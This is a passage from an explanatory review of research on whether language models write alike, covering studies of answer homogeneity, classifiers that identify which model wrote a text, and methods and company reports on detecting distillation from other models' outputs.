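Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison, using answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They separated the ideas either by clustering embeddings or by having Claude Fable 5 label the text. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with labeling, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

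In *Artificial Hivemind*'s comparison of different companies' models, the least similar models averaged 0.71, about the same as two answers with different ideas, and the most similar averaged only about 0.1 more. The comparison with different-idea answers is rough, because one figure is an average and the other a median, and the sets of models differ.

Schaeffer and colleagues say that an effect survives their stricter test. In one of the original experiments, 61.2% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. But those pairs came from a test of how much each model repeats itself, so they don't show that different models agree. The stricter comparison also leaves out every pair that expresses the same idea, so any group of writers, including people, would score higher than this baseline if they sometimes had the same idea.

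Another of the original measures does compare models directly. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models on average. The 50 would all come from one model if every model had its own distinct answers, and from about 22, by the critics' calculation, if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Eight is closer to the first case, but it's hard to say whether eight is high without figures for 25 independent human writers.

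Neither study includes comparable human answers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and if asked for a metaphor, they might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that most were machine-written.

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models scored as well as people or better on standard creativity tests but gave much less varied answers. In one test, which involved listing unrelated words, "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' lists. These results give some support to the claim that models share ideas to an unusual degree, at least on short tasks.

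Models' default answers also understate the range of what they can write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other ways of asking for a metaphor, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The two most effective reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. However, the effective number of ideas didn't rise significantly, and the number of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled. The researchers didn't check whether the new metaphors were good.

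Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between rivers and weavers may oversimplify creative expression, and that embedding similarity may not capture all the variation between answers.

### Similar points in different words

Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models on many features at once. Fifteen were open-weight models from five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), released between 2024 and 2026. The other three were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano. Each model answered 279 requests from the *Artificial Hivemind* collection at least 30 times. The researchers had removed instructions about style and layout from the requests, because those instructions would have made the answers artificially similar.

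For each feature, they measured the average distance between two answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between random answers to any of the requests. They then combined the three:

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{different models}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{same model}}}.$$

A value of 1 means another model's answer is as close as a second answer from the same model, and 0 means it is no closer than a random answer.

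| Feature | Same model | Different models | Random pair | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Sentence-by-sentence distance | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.81 |
| Only one answer uses a list | 7% | 16% | 37% | 0.70 |
| Lack of shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| Only one answer uses headings | 8% | 40% | 51% | 0.24 |
| Only one answer has a stock opening | 7% | 32% | 36% | 0.12 |
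| Only one answer has a stock closing | 10% | 30% | 33% | 0.10 |

The order of the rows supports the researchers' summary that models "say similar things in different words", but N exaggerates the contrast. Random pairs mostly answer different questions, so their content is very far apart. This makes N for embeddings high, and is much the same reason that Jiang and colleagues found such a large effect. In the raw figures, answers from different models were about 74% further apart than answers from the same model.

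Stock openings and closings have the opposite problem. They depend much more on the model than on the question, so a random pair is nearly the same as a pair from different models. N would be close to zero even if the models differed only slightly. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and treat N as a relative ranking. The percentages are easier to interpret. Two answers from the same model differed in whether they used headings 8% of the time, compared with 40% for answers from different models, so models have fairly stable layouts of their own.

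### Are models becoming more alike?

Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. Patel and colleagues report that models from different companies are converging, while Qiu and colleagues conclude that models have become more like themselves but not more like one another. The studies differ in several ways:

| | Patel and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 68 from 12 providers | 15 open-weight models from 5 families |
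| Release dates | March 2023 to July 2026 | 2024 to 2026 |
| Prompts | Alternate uses for 10 objects, and 100 open-ended requests | 279 open-ended requests |
| Answers per model and prompt | 1 | 30 |
| Measures | Embedding distance | 25, including embedding distance |

The alternate-uses task is an old psychological test that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a shoe or a hammer. Patel and colleagues divided the models' release dates into nine periods and compared models from different providers within each period. On this task, the average embedding distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On the open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Their fitted trends show a drop of about 22% on the first task and 4% on the second.

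They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each provider, and distance fell every time, so the trend doesn't depend on a few particular models. But every repetition used the same ten objects, and other objects might give a different result. More companies also entered the market over time, and the newcomers may write more like one another than the early companies did.

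On the measure that both studies used, they agree. Qiu and colleagues found that embedding distance between models fell by 10.0% from 2024 to 2026. The disagreement comes from their other measures:

| Feature | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | −10.0% |
| Sentence-by-sentence meaning | +9.6% |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | +1.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
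| Response length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock openings | +85.1% |
| Stock closings | +169.0% |

Answers can become more alike overall while their sentences match less well. Suppose two models advise someone who can't sleep, and both discuss light, caffeine and a regular bedtime. If one starts adding a page of examples, its general message stays the same, but many of its sentences have no counterpart in the other answer. Differences in length grew by 31.5%, which may explain part of the rise in sentence-by-sentence distance.

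The choice of measure therefore explains most of the apparent contradiction. The task also affects the size of the trend, because the largest fall was on the alternate-uses task, which Qiu and colleagues didn't use. Patel and colleagues also embedded each model's whole list of uses as a single text. If newer models write longer lists, their embeddings could move closer together because each one blends more ideas, even if the individual ideas are no more alike. Comparing the same lists sentence by sentence would help settle this.

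It is harder to tell how much the choice of models matters. Qiu and colleagues tested fairly small open-weight models and couldn't keep their sizes constant from year to year. With only five models a year, a single release can also have a large effect. If none of the five used stock closings, the average distance on that feature would be zero. If one of them then began to use one in every answer, four of the ten pairs would disagree every time and the average would rise to 0.4. The researchers checked their results by resampling prompts, which can't show whether they depend on one unusual model.

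For the same reason, the number of measures that moved in each direction doesn't settle whether models grew apart. Distance between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, but several of the 25 measures overlap, such as the use of lists and their density. The finding that each model's answers became more alike has broader support. The distance between them fell on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, including some from every category.

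### Where the differences appear in training

Qiu and colleagues also compared Tulu 3 with Olmo 3 at matching stages of tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, the average embedding distance between the two was 0.252. It fell to 0.172 after DPO and to 0.164 after the final reinforcement learning stage. Sentence-by-sentence meaning and wording also became more similar.

Earlier experiments on these two families had shown only that each model repeated itself more after DPO. Here the two also became more like each other. However, the same institute developed both using answers from OpenAI's models, so models from two unrelated companies might converge less.

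The same tuning that made the models' content more alike made some of their habits of form easier to tell apart. Many of the differences in layout and phrasing became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning. Later stages widened the differences in headings, stock openings and stock closings, but narrowed the differences in how densely the models used lists.

### A common departure from human prose

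Models can differ from one another and still all differ from people in the same way. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) looked for such a shared difference by having GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories from sources including transcribed interviews, Reddit posts and written recollections. Van Nuenen used three prompts: improve the story, only rewrite it, or improve it while preserving the author's voice.

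When asked to improve the stories, all three models changed all 13 of the study's style markers in the same direction. These are some of the average changes:

| Marker | Change from the original |
|---|---|
| Contractions, such as "can't" | −31% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8% |
| Average word length | +9% |
| Variety of vocabulary (MTLD) | +53% |
| Commas | +67% |
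| Dashes | +326% |

The large increase in dashes starts from a low base, but the share of stories with at least one dash also rose from 26% to 72%. The prompt that only asked for a rewrite had much the same effect on all the markers, so the word "improve" wasn't responsible. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%. With that instruction, GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly increased the use of contractions, but vocabulary still became more varied and function words rarer.

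The rewritten stories also lost much of what had distinguished their individual authors and became more like one another. Van Nuenen tried to match each rewrite to its original by style alone, using word length and patterns of letters. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for guessing.

This is good evidence of a shared direction, though thirteen matching markers are weaker evidence than thirteen independent results would be. Five of them measure vocabulary, and a text with more varied words will tend to score differently on several of those at once. The study also had no human editors for comparison. A person revising a Reddit post might also remove repetition and spell out contractions, so part of the shift may be ordinary editing. Human revisions of the same stories would show how much of the shift is specific to language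 models.

The size of the change in that direction also varied by model, averaging 0.60 standard deviations for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. Treating these averages as positions on a single line, which is a simplification, puts GPT-5.4's rewrites slightly closer to the human originals than to Claude's rewrites. The models also reorganised the stories differently, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini using four or five fewer sentences per story on average and Claude using nine more.

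## Can models still be told apart by their writing?

The three models in Van Nuenen's study all shifted people's stories in the same direction, but by different amounts and with different writing habits. Such differences may be enough to identify which model wrote a text. Researchers test this by training a classifier on texts labelled with the model that wrote them, then trying it on texts that weren't in its training data.

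Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 answers to UltraChat prompts from each of five chat models of late 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model, using at most the first 512 tokens of each. It identified the source of 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with 20% for guessing. For four base models, which had continued passages of web text, accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

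The differences the classifier learned also held on other prompts. In a version with four smaller assistants, a classifier trained on UltraChat answers was right 92.4% of the time on answers to real users' requests from WildChat. Telling apart four sizes of Qwen2.5 was much harder, with 59.8% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing.

### What gives a model away

To find out which features mattered, Sun and colleagues altered the texts in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set:

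| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| The same, with the words shuffled | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| The same, with the letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Layout only, with the words masked | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 74.0% |
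| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 44.7% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% |

Most of the information that identifies a model is in which words it uses and how often, since shuffling the words lowers the accuracy of identifying chat models by only about six points. Layout alone also identifies a chat model most of the time, but it helps little with base models, which mostly write plain text.

The results for paraphrase and translation are more surprising, because GPT-4o mini had rewritten every answer in its own words. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' answers also differ in meaning. But a paraphrase usually keeps the number and order of the points, and often the length and layout, so the classifier may have relied on how an answer was organised as much as on what it claimed. Accuracy fell to 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries, which remove most of that organisation. The classifiers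 were also trained on rewritten text, and one trained only on original answers would probably do worse on a paraphrase.

A simpler classifier that counted single words and pairs of words reached 85.5% accuracy on the chat models, and its weights show which phrases were typical of each model. Typical phrases were "certainly", "overall", "such as" and "below is" for ChatGPT, and "here", "according to" and "based on" for Claude, which often used them to refer to material in the prompt, as in "according to the text". ChatGPT tended to put the main point of each numbered item in bold and to add headings, while Claude used plainer lists, often with no bold type or headings. Even the most common words differed in frequency, with Claude using "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the other models. The first token of an answer was enough for about 50% accuracy.

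Newer models have other habits. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked several leading models to say which model had written a story, news article or opinion piece, and to explain why. They then kept the reasons that came up much more often for one company's texts than for any other's:

- GPT models hedge their claims, point out gaps in the evidence, write aphorisms and leave out the comma before "and" in a list.
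- Claude models treat opposing views charitably, end stories quietly, use dry wit and put spaces around dashes.
- Gemini models pile up adjectives and clichés, give invented people common default names, and mix curly and straight quotation marks.

These profiles can't show that ChatGPT has stopped writing "certainly", because the word would rarely appear in a news article anyway. They also rely on the models' explanations of their answers, which may not be the real reasons. Still, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon described the three companies' styles largely the same way.

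### Why a small difference is enough

An accuracy of 97% might seem to rule out a common AI style. It doesn't, because a classifier needs a consistent difference between two models, not a large one. Suppose that model A or model B wrote a text $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and that both were equally likely beforehand. The odds that A wrote it are

$$\frac{P(A \mid y)}{P(B \mid y)} = \exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_A(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{p_B(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}\right).$$

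Each token adds the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for it, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. In an invented example, A wrote the text and its average advantage is 0.02 nats per token, so it typically gave each token a probability only about 2% higher than B did. Over 300 tokens, the advantage adds up to 6 nats, and the odds in favor of A are $e^6$, or about 400 to 1.

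Ordinary differences in word use can produce such an advantage. If a word makes up 1% of A's tokens and 0.5% of B's, it contributes about 0.002 nats per token. Ten independent differences of this size would add up to the full 0.02.

Some texts will be less typical of A than others. If the differences are small and roughly independent, the variance of the total is about twice its mean, so the total for a 300-token text would average 6 nats with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The total would then point to the wrong model for about 4% of 300-token texts and about 24% of 50-token texts.

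Now suppose that human writing differed from each model's by 0.5 nats a token, 25 times as much as the models differed from each other. The models would share a style distinct from human writing, but a classifier could still tell one model from the other about 96% of the time. Similarly, two lawyers may be recognisable from their favourite phrases although both write like lawyers.

Classification accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how far apart two styles are. The amount of shared wording is more useful. When Sun and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, answers from two different chat models scored 0.50 for shared words, and two answers from the same model scored 0.66. The models' wording clearly differed, but they also had many words in common, partly because they were answering the same question.

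Models can be told apart even when nobody intended them to differ. For *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three one-billion-parameter base models on the same 100 billion tokens. The models differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting weights and the order of the training data. A classifier identified which model had written a text 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The classifier was far from reliable, but it beat guessing even though it would be odd to say the three models have different styles.

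Accuracy also depends on how much text the classifier is trained on. In the same study, six public base models from different developers became steadily easier to tell apart as the classifier's training set grew from 1,000 to a million texts per model, where accuracy reached 85.0%. A higher score in one study than in another may therefore reflect a better-trained classifier rather than more distinctive models.

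### Families, sizes and versions

Models from the same developer have long tended to write alike. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, studied text from models such as GPT-3.5, LLaMA, OPT and T5. They trained a classifier to separate human writing from one model's, using short sequences of letters, words and parts of speech. The share of machine-written texts it caught fell by only one percentage point when they tested it on a different kind of text from a model in the same family, but by 62 points when they tested it on the kind of text it was trained on, written by a model from a different family.

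A model's fingerprint, meaning its consistent habits of wording and layout, therefore depended more on its family than on the kind of text. LLaMA models of different sizes used parts of speech in very similar proportions, but the OPT models varied more. Most of the models compared were not chat assistants, so the gap between families may have been wider than it is among assistants now.

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1. Eight models, one per family, each answered 799 prompts. A classifier that combined measures of layout, grammar, wording and meaning matched 81.4% of the answers to the model that wrote them, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

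This is lower than Sun and colleagues' 97.1%, but it isn't evidence that models have converged since 2024. The newer test had eight candidates instead of five, a simpler classifier, and fewer than 650 training answers per model instead of 10,000. Any of these would make the task harder.

When GPT-4o mini paraphrased the answers in full, accuracy fell to 71.9%. Modarres and colleagues then also cut words from both ends of each answer and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation, and accuracy fell to 55.9%. Accuracy based only on layout, length and punctuation fell from 52.4% on the original answers to 23.1% after all these changes. Accuracy based on wording fell less, from 80.1% to 53.9%.

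Longer texts were easier to identify, as you would expect if small differences add up. In a test on paraphrased and stripped text from answers of at least 400 words, accuracy was about 22% for 50 words from the beginning or middle, about 27% for the last 50 words, and about 50% for the whole answer.

Within families, the classifier had to choose between two models, so guessing would give 50%. These are some of the results with all the measures combined:

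| Pair of models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 61.4% |
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash, two releases | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 79.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.9% |
| Mistral Small, two releases with 24 billion parameters | 94.4% |

Fourteen of the fifteen pairs fell between 61% and 83%. The classifier found some difference in every family, but for most pairs a single answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it. Mistral Small is the exception. Its two releases have the same number of parameters, so the difference must come from something other than size, perhaps a change in how Mistral tuned the model.

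Smaller models trained by distillation could also be told apart from their larger teachers, with 74.6% accuracy for a Llama pair, 77.9% for a Gemma pair, and 99.6% for Mistral NeMo and its student. For the Mistral pair, layout, length and repetition alone gave 99.3% accuracy. Removing formatting and punctuation hardly changed the result, but paraphrasing reduced accuracy to about 73%. The student may therefore have differed mainly in something as simple as how much it repeated itself, which paraphrasing would reduce.

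Modarres and colleagues found that models are hard to tell apart by their wording when they differ only slightly. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 1,200 mathematics examples, then applied the resulting weight change at different strengths. On average, classifiers based on wording could tell the altered versions from the original about 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen. For versions with neighbouring strengths, accuracy was only about 52% for Llama and 57% for Qwen.

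*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a similar gap. From a single output, a classifier identified the model's family 80.4% of the time and the exact model 49.6% of the time. Part of that gap exists only because there are fewer families than models to choose from.

Some leading models can now recognise which company's model wrote a text, without a classifier trained for the task. Desai and colleagues gave them texts by 34 models from 11 companies, one at a time and with no list of candidates. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 97.8% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and Fable 5.2 for 99.8%. Opus 5.5 could even name the company behind two models released after it, so each company's style must carry over from one version to the next. It never named the exact model for a text by any of the 24 models released in 2026, but did so for about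 half the texts from three models released before mid-2025. It had probably seen little text about the newer models, as was probably the case for GPT-4 when it called itself GPT-3.

### When the task leaves little choice

How recognisable a model is also depends on what it has to write. Modarres and colleagues trained their eight-way classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, which contained 40 prompts for each of five tasks:

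| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Arguing a case or giving advice | 95.3% |
| Writing a story or scene | 87.8% |
| Explaining a concept | 84.7% |
| Combining four notes into one text | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a passage | 35.9% |

When someone asks for advice, the model determines the points, their order, the tone and the length. A request to rewrite a passage already fixes most of these, so different models' answers are more alike. The classifier may also have been trained on few such tasks, in which case training it on more rewritten passages would raise the low scores.

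Individual models varied widely around these averages. Claude Haiku 4.5 was recognisable in all 40 of its texts based on notes, while DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 were recognisable in only 15% of theirs. A model with strong writing habits can therefore be recognisable even when its task is tightly constrained.

### When the right answer is missing

Sun and colleagues also used their classifier to test which models resemble each other. They added Microsoft's Phi-4 to the five chat models and trained the classifier on all but one of the six. They then gave it the omitted model's answers, and it had to assign each one to one of the other five models.

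The classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, which was also the most common label for Claude's and Gemini's answers. It attributed 76.0% of DeepSeek's answers and 55.9% of ChatGPT's to Phi-4, and most of Phi-4's to ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

The 82.8% does not by itself show that xAI trained Grok on ChatGPT's outputs, though that explanation may seem more likely because Grok cited OpenAI's policy in 2023. The classifier had no "none of these" option, so it had to pick the nearest model, however distant. Small advantages also add up over the length of an answer. If ChatGPT's habits fit Grok's answers better than the next model's by only 0.01 nats a token, the odds in favour of ChatGPT after 300 tokens would be about 20 to 1. A large majority can therefore mean that ChatGPT was consistently a slightly better match.

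The result also doesn't show which models were trained on another's output. The test used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Phi-4 came out that December, so ChatGPT can't have acquired its style from Phi-4. The influence ran the other way, because Microsoft used GPT-generated text to build Phi-4. DeepSeek's link to Phi-4 could come from a common source, such as text by OpenAI's models, even if neither was trained on the other's answers.

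ChatGPT could also be the nearest model to many others just because its style is close to the average. If each model's style is a point in space, with ChatGPT in the middle and four others each one unit away at right angles to one another, then each of the four is 1 unit from ChatGPT and about 1.4 units from the other three. A forced choice would assign all four to ChatGPT, even if each company had developed its style independently. ChatGPT could be in the middle because many companies copied it, or because most companies want a polite and orderly assistant.

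Sun and colleagues didn't include an assistant tuned only on human-written answers, such as OpenAssistant's, as a control. If the classifier assigned most of that assistant's answers to ChatGPT too, the result for Grok would be much weaker evidence of copying. The researchers offer the method as a way to assess similarity between models, which is a more modest use than identifying which model's outputs another was trained on.

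Removing the list of candidates doesn't fully solve the problem. In Desai and colleagues' test, the models could name any developer, but even the three most accurate models correctly identified the developer of only 12% to 35% of texts from the eight smaller or less familiar companies. They often answered "Claude" or "GPT" instead. When they wrongly attributed an open-weight model's text to Claude, they usually cited few of the traits that distinguish Claude's writing, which suggests they were defaulting to a familiar name.

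The reasons given for an attribution can help distinguish a real resemblance from a default guess. Opus 5.5 attributed to Claude 88% of texts by Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and nearly all texts by the later Kimi K3. But it found far more of Claude's traits in K3's texts, including endings that return to the opening. Claude may have been mostly a default guess for K2's texts, while K3 seems to write more like Claude.

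## Which models are being copied now, and how can it be shown?

Kimi K3's resemblance to Claude would have been unusual in 2023, when nearly every open project that copied a chatbot copied one of OpenAI's. Developers now have many strong models to learn from, and some openly name the ones they used. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 series of public models with documented teachers. GPT-4o was the main teacher for four of them and DeepSeek-R1 for another four. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview and Zhipu's GLM-4.6 had two each, and Mistral's Mixtral had one. The researchers picked these series to test a detection method, so the counts don't measure each teacher's share of the field, but they do show that developers also train on the outputs of models other than ChatGPT.

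Undisclosed copying is harder to show. The evidence comes either from the owner of the copied model, who can see who sent the prompts, or from outsiders who compare the two models' writing.

### What the companies say

In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation that it suspected came from DeepSeek, but gave no details. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek said that it had not intentionally put OpenAI's outputs into its base model's pretraining data, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeated the accusation in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected outputs.

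The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A news summary, *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 (about 1% of the total) to DeepSeek.

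According to VentureBeat, Anthropic identified Moonshot by matching information attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, not by writing style. Anthropic also said it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Such records can be much stronger evidence than a resemblance between two models' answers, but only Anthropic can check them, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

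The exchanges may also have had less effect on prose than you would expect from their number. MiniMax's and Moonshot's were mostly about programming and using software tools, and DeepSeek's were about reasoning. A model could learn a lot from millions of coding sessions without learning how Claude ends a story. It might still pick up Claude's style, since coding sessions also contain explanations and summaries, and K3's stories and essays do seem to have Claude's habits.

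Google has similarly complained of an attempt to clone Gemini with more than 100,000 prompts, according to an NBC News report cited in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

### What Chinese documents describe

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. Its report, published in The Straits Times in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes how the practice of using US models to train Chinese ones has spread from universities into industry. Companies now sell or build software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepare the training material.

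OpenAI's models are still prominent in the examples. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Qwen2.5-72B. An Alibaba team used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. As late as February 2026, a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described training a model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating AI agents. An old model can therefore keep influencing new ones long after better models have replaced it, because its answers are cheap and have already been saved.

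Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in July 2026. According to a US official, they said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments. The universities and companies in these examples did not respond to Reuters. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed Washington's view that large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up, and also credited engineering, data and model design.

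At least one Chinese company, ByteDance, has reportedly banned its developers from distilling outside models. If it enforces the ban, its models should get less of their style from American ones. That would fit Doubao-Pro's low similarity to GPT-4o in the earlier comparison, although the comparison can't show why the similarity was low.

### A family tree of favourite words

Sam Paech, a developer in Melbourne who runs the EQ-Bench tests of language models, tried to trace copying from the models' writing. In May 2025, DeepSeek released R1-0528, an update to R1. Paech thought it sounded different from the first version, and suggested that DeepSeek had probably switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's.

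His program gives many models the same creative writing prompts, then lists the words and short phrases that each model uses far more often than people do. It treats these like inherited traits. Software from evolutionary biology records which models overuse each one and searches for the family tree that needs the fewest gains and losses. In the resulting trees, R1-0528 had moved away from OpenAI's models and toward Google's.

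The shift is more informative than a single resemblance would be, because DeepSeek built both versions of R1 on the same base model. Chatbot text in the pretraining data can't explain the difference between them, so something in the later training must have changed. DeepSeek may have used a new teacher model, but it may instead have used a new reward model or new instructions that happened to favour prose like Gemini's.

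The tree adds little evidence of copying. The software places every model on some branch, even models that learned nothing from any of the others. It also gives each model only one parent, though a student can learn from several teachers, as Koala did. The method records only whether a word is a favourite, not how much each model overuses it. The trees also come without an error rate. Measuring one would require running the software on students whose teachers are known.

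### Sentence patterns instead of words

Experiments with known teachers show that the obvious ways to identify a model's teacher often fail. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on answers from one of five models, then tried to identify the teacher from the student's outputs. The five teachers were two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2, and the tasks were summarising, answering questions and following Alpaca's instructions.

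Researchers first looked for the teacher whose answers were most similar to the student's. On one set of science questions, the answers from a student of the smaller Llama were slightly closer to those of the larger Llama and Mixtral than to its own teacher's. A classifier using only similarity scores did barely better than guessing. The researchers then measured perplexity, which is lower when a candidate teacher predicts the student's text better. A teacher should predict its own student's writing well, but Gemma predicted its student's summaries much worse than other candidates did.

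Parts of speech worked better. A tagging program replaces each word with its grammatical class, so "the old bridge collapsed" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. Wadhwa and colleagues took the 50 most common sequences of four tags in the teachers' answers, trained a classifier to identify the teacher from those sequences, then ran it on the students' answers. In the paper's main table, its accuracy ranged from 51% to 71% across seven datasets, where guessing would score 20%.

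Tag sequences were modestly more accurate than ordinary words, averaging about 60% compared with 54% for sequences of up to four words. On Alpaca's instructions, the words did slightly better. The classifier also had to choose one of the five candidates. Wadhwa and colleagues call the practical value of this accuracy unclear.

### Comparing a student with its earlier self

Rawat and colleagues found a reason why the obvious methods fail. Some models' text is easy for any model to predict, so a student may give it a higher probability than its own teacher's text. Their solution is to measure how much the student has changed. They take an earlier version of the student, called the reference, and have both versions score every candidate teacher's answers. If $\ell_R$ and $\ell_S$ are the average losses per token of the reference and the student on the answers of candidate $k$, the candidate's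 score is

$$f_k = \ell_R(k) - \ell_S(k).$$

In an invented example, the student has a loss of 0.40 on Llama's answers and 0.60 on Qwen's, while the reference had losses of 0.45 and 0.90. Training lowered the loss by 0.05 on Llama's answers and by 0.30 on Qwen's, which suggests that Qwen was the teacher, even though the student's loss is lower on Llama's answers.

To test this, the researchers trained small models on about 1,000 mathematics answers from one of three teachers and kept the 19 students that had improved. The method identified the right teacher for all 19 from four candidates, one of which was a decoy. Using the student's probabilities alone, without the reference, never identified the right teacher for students of Qwen3 or GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In a separate run, 32 training examples were enough for the method to identify each of the three teachers. It also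 picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it.

Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher at all is harder. The method checks whether the best candidate's lead over the second is large enough on two sets of prompts. This detected 13 of the 19 students, but only one of the seven that had learned from Llama. The researchers also tested the method with the true teacher removed from the list. They got no false accusations when they had set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, but five out of 19 when they had set it without that teacher. An investigator looking into a new teacher would have to set the threshold the second way.

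The method also needs the student's token probabilities and a suitable earlier version of the student, and it works best when the teacher's reasoning is visible. When Rawat and colleagues gave it only R1's final answers, without the reasoning, it did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven students. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's closed models usually hide or summarise their reasoning, which makes them the hardest teachers to identify this way.

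Some teacher models use phrases or formatting that are easy to spot. Llama 3.3 70B used headings of the form "## Step N" in all 200 sampled mathematics answers, about seven times per answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of its answers, and QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "I've got this problem" in 17.5%. A student model that uses Llama's headings throughout may well have been trained on Llama's answers, but a developer can avoid the headings by giving Llama a different prompt. A strongly customised prompt also disrupted the main method, which then identified the teacher for only two of four students. Adding examples of the student's answers to the candidate teachers' prompts raised this to three.

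Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models whose teachers are unknown. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, R1 ranked well ahead of the other candidate teachers. The timing fits, since R1 was released between the preview version of QwQ, which served as the reference, and the final one. For R1 itself, o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top.

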